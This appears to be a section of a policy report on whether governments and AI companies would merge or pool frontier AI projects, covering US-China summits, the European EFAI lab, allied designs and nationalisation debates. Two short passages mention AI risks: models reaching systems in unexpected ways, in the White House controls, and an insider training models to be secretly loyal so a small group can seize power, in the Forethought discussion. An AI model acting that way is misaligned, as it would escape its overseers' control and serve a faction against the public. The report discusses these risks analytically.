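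The players usually formed four teams. Two represented governments, normally the United States and China, and two represented technology companies such as Google or Baidu. In each turn, a team decided how to divide its research effort and chose up to two other actions, which could be almost anything from a new law to a cyberattack. Teams made these choices before learning what the others had done, and could keep some of them secret. A facilitator then decided what happened. Each team had its own ways to win, but it was also possible for all the teams to lose.

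Companies typically sided with their own government, which split the game into an American bloc and a Chinese one. Players spied widely and very often stole model weights or research secrets. When one bloc seemed about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Companies also raced each other, and they tended to stress safety to governments but give it less priority in private.

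Players found cooperation hard, and usually achieved it only after a government nationalised companies, which was easier for the Chinese team, or formed a public-private partnership, which was easier for the American team. Even when teams had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they had trouble trusting each other, and deception was common.

A government can order its own companies to work together, but it has no such power over a foreign government. Evidence that government intervention helps cooperation therefore does not show that nationalised projects would join forces with rival states. The blocs in the game are more relevant, because companies lined up along national borders even though they were private. This suggests that rivalry between countries can divide projects without nationalisation.

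The game is still weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators helped design it and ruled on the players' more inventive actions. They then wrote the paper with a colleague who led them through a structured discussion of what they remembered. Facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. As the paper acknowledges, a facilitator who expected deception or national blocs could have unintentionally encouraged them.

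The players were also unusual. In at least ten games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen, more than half were training to. Their knowledge of the subject probably made their choices more realistic, but many probably arrived with similar ideas about how an AI race would go. The rules may also have made cooperation harder, because each team had only two actions per turn and a team that used one to negotiate had one left for everything else.

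Running the games made the facilitators much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. It also made them more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. In the earlier model's terms, such an agreement would lower enmity, because a country has less to fear from losing if it expects to keep its own government. But the losing country would have to trust the winner to honour the agreement after the winner had become far stronger.

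### What the governments agreed in September

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries would also set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

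China's cabinet, the State Council, announced the same two things but called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. AI is seventh in the Chinese list of eight results, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces.

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Berkowitz reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text did not use it. The disagreement probably does not affect what the channel covers. Prestige may have influenced what each government called the agreement, but it did not stop them from making it.

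CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each would have to tell the other.

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, three months before Kennedy proposed a joint Moon landing. The hotline lasted but the joint landing never happened, so rivals can agree to warn each other while refusing to share a major project.

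An AI channel may be harder to use than the hotline. The American and Soviet governments controlled their own nuclear weapons and would have known if they had launched one by mistake. Private companies run most frontier AI, so a government first has to learn of an incident from a company. It may not know for days whether the cause was an accident, a theft or a deliberate attack. Reporting the incident could also embarrass the company and reveal what its model can do, which gives a government a reason to stay quiet.

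### What Shenzhen added

In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "jointly develop and govern" AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He went on to talk about common rules and standards, although "jointly develop" sounds close to a joint lab. China had an obvious interest in joint development because it was behind, so Wang's offer is weak evidence about how seriously China takes the risks.

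The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific on 10 November. The Reuters story *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against "illusions" about their differences. At the September summit, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

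Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had reached one new understanding on AI, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, so the new understanding covers more decisions. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to approving a computer's choice in a few seconds, and neither country could easily check what the other's commanders were doing.

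BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on minimum safety rules. That claim needs better support, because the outlet is minor and the report did not include any actual rules. It also fits badly with EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), which reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI in Shenzhen the same day, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

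Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders were friendly in person, with a brief hug and some hand-holding, but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. BigGo Finance reported that the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of talks planned for November.

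### How far the two countries have joined forces

The incident channel belongs to the lowest of the five degrees of joining forces, and the governments had agreed to it without publishing rules for its use. Exchanging test methods would take them part of the way to the second degree, testing each other's models. But a country can explain how it tests for dangerous abilities without giving foreigners access to its models or even revealing the results. The promise about military decisions does not involve joining forces, because each side restrains only itself.

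The third degree is sharing computing power, and American policy was moving in the opposite direction. The lab Goldstein and Salib propose would require the United States to help China match its computing power, while the export controls are meant to keep China behind.

The four reasons for refusing a merger help explain why the countries started with an incident channel. It gives away few secrets and hardly changes the balance of power, and if one side stops using it, the other is not much worse off. A joint lab would expose both countries to much larger losses. This does not show that either government considered a lab and rejected it, since neither is known to have offered one.

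The US restrictions on chip sales to China are better evidence about motives because they cost American companies revenue. Selling chips does not give the buyer any American model weights, so fear of what China would do with the extra computing power explains the restrictions better than fear of leaks does. The United States imposed them without owning any of its leading AI developers, so in this case rivalry was enough to prevent sharing without nationalisation.

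## Allied governments: the European Future AI Lab and plans for a shared American-led project

In December 2026, seven European governments agreed to set up an AI laboratory. Unlike the United States and China, they are allies, and none of them fears an attack by the others. If government control by itself made projects hard to merge, these governments should have trouble too.

### What the seven governments launched

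Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. According to the Élysée, they will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create the lab. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* put the initial funding at over €1 billion and said the aim was to rely less on American and Chinese providers.

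The private commitments total €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. The governments are contributing time on their supercomputers, but Paperjam's *IA* reported that each country had yet to settle exactly how much.

Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and nobody read before publication, estimates the total at 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that train AI models. If that is right, the lab will have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running day and night. McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU also wants companies to build "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The lab's share of computing power would be about a ninth of one gigafactory's.

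Le Fil IA also reported that the lab would study new designs for AI, such as models of the physical world. The lab is too small to outspend American companies on larger versions of their existing models, so a different kind of model is probably its best chance of reaching the frontier.

It is less clear who will be in charge. According to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026), the lab will be a non-profit, and its advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, who runs the Polish research institute IDEAS. But the committee can only advise, while control would mean choosing the director, deciding what to train and being able to cut off the computing time. Since the supercomputers are public machines, a government that fell out with its partners could presumably stop lending its own. That makes the lab less secure but much less risky to join.

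Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens made separate pledges at the same summit. Their plans look more like ordinary business partnerships than the joining of forces described in Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). Mistral, the French AI developer, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, will develop computing capacity. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will create chip design centres, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The French presidency thinks the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to the EU's economy by 2030–35, a very optimistic figure for projects that have barely begun.

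### A new lab alongside the old ones

EFAI probably grew out of the European Frontier AI initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. The two projects share their main sponsors, a non-profit structure and an interest in models of the physical world. By January the initiative had the backing of 30 leading researchers and was due to launch in late March (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*). In February its planners still had not decided on funding, a location or a leader (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*).

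If the lab is the same project that was announced earlier, the governments took about a year to go from announcement to launch, and the lab will not start work until the second quarter of 2027. The delay had some benefit, since the number of countries rose from two to seven. Still, the delay suggests that friendly governments can take a long time to agree on terms even when they have little to fear from each other.

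EFAI adds a lab without merging existing national projects. Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is running its own contest to create frontier labs. According to SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, the agency will offer up to ten teams as much as €25 million each over several stages, dropping some teams after each one. After two years, up to three teams will remain, and SPRIND will support each in raising up to €1 billion. Teams from across Europe can apply, but SPRIND's vision is "three frontier AI labs for Europe", while EFAI aims to build one.

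In June 2026, the German research centre DFKI and its French counterpart Inria also agreed to set up a binational AI centre (DFKI, 2026). An older project, OpenEuroLLM, brings together universities, supercomputing centres and companies, including Germany's Aleph Alpha Research and France's LightOn, to build language models, according to ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley*.

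These projects can help each other while keeping their own staff and plans, and EFAI does not require any of them to close. EFAI therefore fits the third of the five degrees of joining forces, sharing computing power, though it also involves some shared funding and staff. It could become a project under joint control if the governments give it authority over their other AI work.

European governments have been more generous when each can spend its money at home. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 EU countries launched an industrial AI project in September 2026 that should direct over €10 billion into European technology. The project uses an EU scheme under which each government normally subsidises companies in its own country as part of a common plan. It has more than twice as many participating countries as EFAI and involves about ten times as much money.

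### Why middle powers have more reason to pool

Suppose a frontier AI project costs 10 units and each of seven countries can afford to spend 2. None can build one alone, but any five can together. A country that joins gives up no lead over its partners, because it had none. If the United States had 100 units to spend, it could build one alone. Taking partners would save it a little money, but it would have to share something it could have had to itself.

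The same example shows how pooling can fail. The project needs only five contributors, so each country can hope to be one of the two that do not pay. Not paying is especially tempting if the lab publishes its work, since a country can then use the results without contributing. The seven governments had not fixed their contributions when they launched EFAI, so they may still argue over who pays.

A big advantage of open research for a joint project is that partners have fewer secrets to leak. But American and Chinese companies can also use the published results, and have more computing power to do so. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wanted a less open lab. Its *Frontier AI initiative*, written about the earlier Franco-German plan, argued that a joint lab should do security-sensitive research with both military and civilian uses, and would need strong protection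 against espionage. Such a lab would be more useful to the governments that own it, but they would have to trust each other more.

A bigger problem for EFAI is that even pooled funding may not be enough. CFG says the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a budget that covers one model today would cover only about a twelfth of one in two years. The cost projections in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* imply that costs double each year, in which case the same budget would cover only a quarter of a model after two years.

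CFG separately estimated that a "CERN for AI" in Europe would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. If EFAI's first €1 billion has to last five years, the CERN for AI would spend at least fifty times as much per year. The middle powers have good reasons to pool their resources, but so far have pooled far less than they would need to catch up.

### What still divides the Europeans

Governments like to host large projects because the site brings jobs and some control. The EU's gigafactory programme invites companies to bid for seven separate sites. McNeil reported that the EU was offering €10 billion and hoped to attract another €20 billion from investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened.

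At the minimum size, the seven gigafactories would have 700,000 chips in total. Belfield expects the largest possible training run in 2030 to need the equivalent of tens of millions of H100s, an Nvidia chip that was among the best available when he wrote. The gap is smaller than it looks because each newer chip is equivalent to several H100s, but splitting the chips between seven sites would make it harder to use them all for one model.

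National champions, the companies that governments most want to succeed, are another obstacle. If a lab that France's president had helped to create gave away better models than Mistral could sell, he would face an awkward choice between the two. The Frontier AI plan avoided this by focusing on research not yet ready for the market. It would then turn successful work into new companies and, in CFG's account, hand them over once "private capital can take over". That postpones the argument about national champions until a valuable new company has to choose where to put its headquarters.

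Companies from different European countries have found it easier to make deals. In 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, which is more than EFAI's private backers have promised over five years. ASML got shares and Mistral remained a French company, so neither the Dutch nor the French government lost a national champion. Cross-border takeovers happen too, but the buyer may come from outside Europe. The American chip company AMD bought Silo AI, a Finnish company that ITPro describes as Europe's largest private AI lab, for $665 million. Silo AI's co-founder, Peter Sarlin, went on to co-lead OpenEuroLLM.

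Reliance on the United States gives the Europeans a reason to cooperate with each other, but it limits what they can do. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said at the Paris summit that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the previous year. In a June report, the Commission listed five American companies as the EU's top cloud providers and warned that dependence on foreign providers could expose data and interrupt services, according to McNeil.

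EFAI might help Europe depend less on American models, but it would still need American chips, as Stan noted about the gigafactories. The US government could restrict the supply if it objected to what the lab was building. Europe has some leverage because ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. A trade war over these products would hurt both sides, so each has a reason to prefer a partnership.

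### Belfield's American-led partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States build frontier AI together with its allies and private companies. They would begin with a pilot project and invest more if it went well, then bring in the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Starting small helps with the commitment problem, because a country could learn how its partners behaved before it had much to lose.

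Allies would join partly to get advanced chips. Belfield proposes combining the partnership with a treaty under which a country could import such chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. This would be a powerful incentive, though an ally might reasonably see it as a threat.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five, including avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. On those three, private companies come second and national projects last. Belfield therefore expects a government project without allies to provoke rivals more than a private one would. His rankings support the idea that nationalisation makes rivalry worse, though he had no nationalised frontier project to observe.

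National projects rank first on security, but Belfield also lists security as a possible advantage of an allied project. Both could be true if company security is so poor that an allied project at a few well-guarded sites would improve on it, even while leaking more than a purely American project. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

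The allied project ranks last on feasibility. This matters more than one low score out of seven usually would, because the project can only deliver its advantages if the governments set it up.

### Fighters and particle physics as models

The F-35 programme, Belfield's model for sharing costs and benefits, shows that allies will pay for an American-led project without getting equal control. Britain contributed about $2 billion to the fighter's development, more than any other foreign partner, but threatened to pull out in 2006 because the Americans would not share technology it needed to operate the aircraft independently. Turkey made parts for the F-35 and planned to buy about 100, but the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system.

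The power to expel a partner makes a joint project safer for the United States to start, but gives the partner a reason to hesitate. An AI partner might be in a weaker position than Turkey or Britain, because a country that has received its fighters can keep flying them for a while without American help, while the United States can immediately cut off access to an AI model on American servers. If the partner has the model weights, however, the United States can never be sure of getting every copy back.

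CERN is a more equal partnership. Its members pay roughly according to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. Belfield thinks it is a poor template for frontier AI, again because of AI's military uses and the danger of espionage. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results public, so a foreign spy would have little to steal. An AI lab with the same rules would have to publish its best models.

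CFG has a higher opinion of CERN as a precedent, mainly because it gets people from many countries to work together and share resources. CFG suggests doing the same in a European AI lab, so that researchers would be less inclined to defend their own country's share of the budget. But it wants the lab to avoid decisions by consensus, which slowed earlier European projects. These views are compatible, because CERN is a reasonable guide to running an open European research lab like EFAI but a much worse one for a lab that might give its owners a military advantage.

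### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought set out a design it called "Intelsat for AGI". The United States and other countries created Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. In Forethought's version, the United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority. The members would share the power to shut the project down, and no single member would hold all the model weights.

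The 52% share mainly addresses American worries about relative gains. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, and the others could never outvote it. Being the recognised leader should also satisfy some of the country's desire for prestige.

The model of mergers from earlier in the report illustrates how much control matters, even among allies. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of a safe outcome if it goes alone, would certainly beat its allies to AGI, and has an enmity of only 0.2 toward them. If it had a 50% chance of controlling a joint project, it should join only if doing so raised the chance of a safe outcome to at least 89%. If it had a 90% chance of control, raising the chance of a safe outcome to 82% would be enough.

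The two-thirds rule protects the allies because the United States, with 52% of the votes, could not win a major decision alone. It would need at least another 14.7 percentage points, or about 31% of the other members' votes. If there were eight other members with 6% each, the United States would need the support of any three, and six would have to vote against it to block a decision. An individual ally would therefore have very little power, and the United States could probably win most votes by offering something to its three closest allies.

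The voting rules in Forethought's plan closely resemble Intelsat's original ones. The United States began with 61% of Intelsat's votes, and important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member had. It therefore had to win over about 32% of the other members' votes, almost the same proportion as in Forethought's plan.

The American majority did not last, because Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped each member at 40% of the votes. Allies might find this encouraging, but an American negotiator could see it as a warning that partners will ask for more power once they have joined. The Soviet Union never accepted the arrangement and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, so American leadership of the allies did not bring in the main competitor.

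Forethought's proposed shared shutdown controls address the commitment problem, since allies' votes are of little use if the United States can ignore them and keep the machines running. An ally that can help to stop the machines has a remedy that Britain lacked in 1946, when Congress ended nuclear cooperation. It is hard to decide how many members should have to agree to a shutdown. Suppose there are nine, and each has an independent 5% chance in a given year of wanting a shutdown for selfish reasons. If any one of them can stop the project, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown is 37% a year. If two have to agree, it falls to about 7%, but an ally with a good reason to stop the project then needs to persuade another member.

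Dividing the weights among the sites answers the security objection. In the earlier example, five sites each held a full copy, and each had a 2% chance of theft per year, so the chance of the model being stolen in a year was just under 10%. If each site instead held one of five pieces, and a thief needed three to rebuild the model, the chance would fall to about 1 in 13,000. That assumes the thefts are independent, but a good intelligence agency would probably try similar methods at all five sites. Unless the project develops a secure way to run the pieces separately, it also has to bring them together to run the model, and the computers that do this would still be a valuable target.

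Division also makes it harder for a member to leave with the whole model, but it does less to stop engineers from taking home what they have learned. Such knowledge was the most valuable thing Britain gained from Los Alamos.

### Whether Washington would agree

Neither design fits American policy in 2026 well. Both would require the US government to bring its leading companies into a project with foreign governments, and the Trump administration had only just persuaded six of them to sign a voluntary accord. The administration also had no frontier project of its own to offer. A 52% majority is generous by the standards of international organisations, but Washington would give up control over major decisions that American companies and officials could otherwise make without asking anyone abroad.

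President Trump has also attacked the EU's technology regulations, as McNeil reported, and he opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit in November. In July 2025 he ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. The programme treats allies as customers who can buy the technology but have no vote on how Americans develop it.

Allied funding is unlikely to persuade the United States to accept a shared project soon, even if training costs rise as Belfield expects, because the country already attracts most of the world's private AI investment. Allied funding would matter more if that investment largely disappeared while training costs kept rising. Allied governments could also offer electricity, sites and cooperation over chip-making machines, though Washington may be able to get all of these through ordinary trade deals.

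The F-35 model is the more likely of the two to win American support, because the United States could keep control and admit allies gradually. An American government would still have to believe it needed a joint project. Nick Bostrom's suggestion that people and governments around the world buy shares in an AI company would be easier for the United States, which would not need to create a project.

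A president who wanted a joint project would have to convince allies that it would outlast the next election. The president could sign an executive agreement alone, as Roosevelt did at Quebec, but a successor could abandon it. A treaty would be more durable, but it would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators would have to explain to their voters why foreign governments should have any say over American AI.

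## Governments and the AI companies on their own soil

An American president has to persuade foreign governments to join an AI project, but American companies have less choice because they work under American law. The government can take a company over, give it orders or hire it. Government and company therefore rarely negotiate as equals, and they argue mostly about the terms on which they will work together.

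The Manhattan Project relied heavily on private contractors. DuPont built and ran the Hanford plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the army decided what the plant would make. An AI developer can bargain harder than DuPont could, because it has plenty of other customers, its engineers can resign, and the government has no comparable team of its own. It also has some legal protection against seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and he gave them back.

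A dispute with its government can still do a company serious harm. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the military use of Claude, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with other defence contractors as well.

### The forecast of a merger

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence or keep it from Chinese spies. He expected the government, the cloud companies and the AI labs to form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts. He also expected the leading labs to merge into it "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

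The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended its "Manhattan Project-like program" that November. The details were closer to Apollo than to the single government laboratory the name suggests. The commission asked Congress for long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and asked the defence secretary to give the project priority for supplies. Companies could have accepted all of this and kept competing with each other.

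Two years later, Congress had not created the programme and the leading labs had not merged. The nearest thing was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an order comparing it to the Manhattan Project. Under it, the Energy Department uses the national laboratories' data and supercomputers to build AI tools for science, with companies as partners. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so he could still be right, but the government would have to move much faster.

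### Control by small steps

The rival forecast, also from 2024, is that the government will tighten its control one measure at a time and never need a merger. Its supporters call this "soft nationalisation". For example, a government could first ask companies to report large training runs, then require approval for them, and finally ban some. It could also place advisers in a company, then take seats on the board, then choose the chief executive. In 2008 the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, but the companies kept their private shareholders.

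The reasons for this forecast are mostly practical. Google and Meta are among the most valuable companies in the world, and their AI research is closely tied to the rest of their businesses. A takeover would lead to lawsuits and lower share prices. Many American officials also think competition is the reason their country leads in AI. The government has little reason to take over these companies if smaller measures can meet its security concerns.

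Soft nationalisation fits events better than Aschenbrenner's forecast does, but it is also harder to disprove, because almost any new rule counts as another step. The steps in 2026 did not all go in the same direction. For example, an earlier draft of the June executive order would have given the government up to 90 days' early access to new models instead of 30, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the final version (Fortune, 2026). The companies still have considerable influence over the terms if they can get a demand cut by two-thirds.

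The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed in September, had no deadlines until the administration's AI task force agreed some with the companies on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each promised that by 31 December they would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

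The controls are meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible aim, but the promises are voluntary and the auditors have no set date to finish. Each company chooses its own auditor and sets its own standards. None of the deadlines requires companies to test each other's models or warn each other about incidents, so they could meet them without joining forces.

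The government may ask for more. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, which suggests that the administration sees the accord partly as a security matter. Early in December, the National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, a request about what the companies study as well as how carefully they study it.

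Outsiders cannot easily tell how much control the government already has over AI companies. In September a coalition of groups asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules. If secrecy also keeps Chinese officials from telling a safety review from military direction, they may assume that American companies are already part of a national project and respond accordingly.

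### Public ownership

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half the shares in companies such as OpenAI and put them in a national wealth fund. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked to see him. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman said he could not support 50% but wanted the public to own some of the industry. Trump also liked the idea of a "partnership with the American public". His administration had taken a 10% stake in the chip company Intel the year before.

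In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defended government stakes in major companies and argued that critics overlook their "civic dividends". Donald Kimball (2026) objected in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that Sanders's plan would give the government too much control and a reason to keep the companies from failing. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wanted to go further than Sanders. He compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and said it was too dangerous to leave to "oligarchs".

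These writers were mainly arguing about money and power inside the United States, but their plans would also affect the race. A fund that owned half of every developer would do equally well whichever of them reached AGI first, so in the terms of the earlier model it would have no enmity toward any of them. It could use its votes to make the companies slow down or share safety work. But the executives and the other shareholders would still want to win, and the government would earn more if it let the companies release their models quickly. Kimball's objection is strongest here, since the government would be regulating companies whose profits it shared.

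A government's reason for nationalising a company may matter as much as the size of its stake. If the aim is to share out the wealth from AI, a foreign partner is welcome as long as it pays. A government that took over the companies because it saw AI as a weapon of mass destruction, as Ackerman describes it, would be very reluctant to let foreigners in.

### One Western project or several

Merging the American developers would not necessarily make AI safer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares how one project and several would affect racing, the theft of model weights and the concentration of power. Forethought describes it as a rough research note, and published it about a year before its "Intelsat for AGI" design.

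A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though its own teams might still compete. Forethought thinks the benefit could be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow the companies down and competition does some good. Rivals look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and a country with a long lead has time to pause when AI becomes most dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive.

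Forethought adds that a government which merged its AI companies to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, even if it was well ahead. Apollo supports this, because its funding depended on the Moon race. If Congress had funded a project as a race to AGI, the project's leaders could have trouble explaining why they had stopped to run more tests.

Merging AI companies into a single project would leave fewer security systems that could fail and let thieves in, and the project could expect the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had combined. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China.

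Suppose a criminal gang has a 3% chance each year of stealing the weights from each of three companies, and a foreign intelligence agency has a 20% chance. If the thefts are independent, the gang has about a 9% chance of getting at least one model and the agency about a 49% chance. A single well-guarded project might cut the gang's chance to 1%. But the agency might put much more effort into the one remaining target, so that its chance fell only to 40%, and if it succeeded it would get the best model in the West.

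Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. If there were only one project, fewer people outside it would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would also work more closely with the government, which would make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize power. Someone inside might even train the models to be secretly loyal to that person. A government could impose checks and balances and later remove them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

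Forethought's best guess is that centralising AI development would probably be harmful overall, but it argues more firmly that nobody should be confident either way. It expects the difference between a good and a bad single project to matter more than the number of projects. In one of the better designs it describes, the central project would only train base models and test their safety, and several companies would then adapt and sell them.

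It also rejects the argument that a single project is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and still cover their costs. A government could also stop the leader from getting too far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of older models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

Forethought's preference for several projects depends on the government regulating them and helping to protect their model weights. By December 2026 the companies' main safety promises to the White House were still voluntary, so that part of the argument looks weaker than it did two years earlier. But a government that regulates several companies badly would probably run a single project badly too, as Forethought also argues, so this weakness does not make a single project more attractive. Forethought estimates the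 risk of disaster from misaligned AI at under 10%, lower than many people do. Someone who thought the risk much higher could accept its reasoning about power and still prefer a merger.

### How Beijing steers its developers

The Chinese government has more ways to influence its AI developers than the American government does, and it has used them without taking the companies over. A company that must register its model before offering it to the public has a strong reason to find out first what officials will accept. When chips are scarce, control over computing power gives a government even more influence. A government that hands out chips can decide which developer grows fastest, and could push two struggling developers to join forces by offering them only enough chips for one large training run.

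Beijing is not known to have done this to its leading developers, which still compete with each other. Outsiders can see China's rules and investments much more clearly than the private conversations between officials and executives, so they may underestimate how much the government steers these companies.

The Chinese government's power over AI companies is easiest to see when one tries to leave. In March 2025, Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The company raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the move also let it avoid American restrictions on investing in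 Chinese AI firms.

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. The following spring, China's planning commission cited national security and ordered Meta to undo the purchase. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. In August, Manus told customers that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the sale, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

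China undid Meta's acquisition of Manus more than three months after it had closed, even though the buyer was American, the seller was by then a Singapore company, and both wanted the deal. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this a rare reversal for a prominent cross-border technology deal. Such reversals are rare partly because they are awkward to carry out. In this case, Manus could delete data but could not remove what Meta's engineers had already learned.

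China Money Network attributes the order to China's wish to keep American companies from acquiring its AI talent and intellectual property, which is a concern about what the other side would gain. Prestige may also have mattered, since Manus was a well-known Chinese success, but a government concerned only with prestige could have settled for keeping the name and the headquarters. Manus makes AI agents and was far from being a national AGI project. If Beijing would not let Meta own it, it would be even less likely to let an American lab merge with DeepSeek.

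### An American order against all foreigners

The United States went further in one respect when the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend all access by foreign nationals to the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

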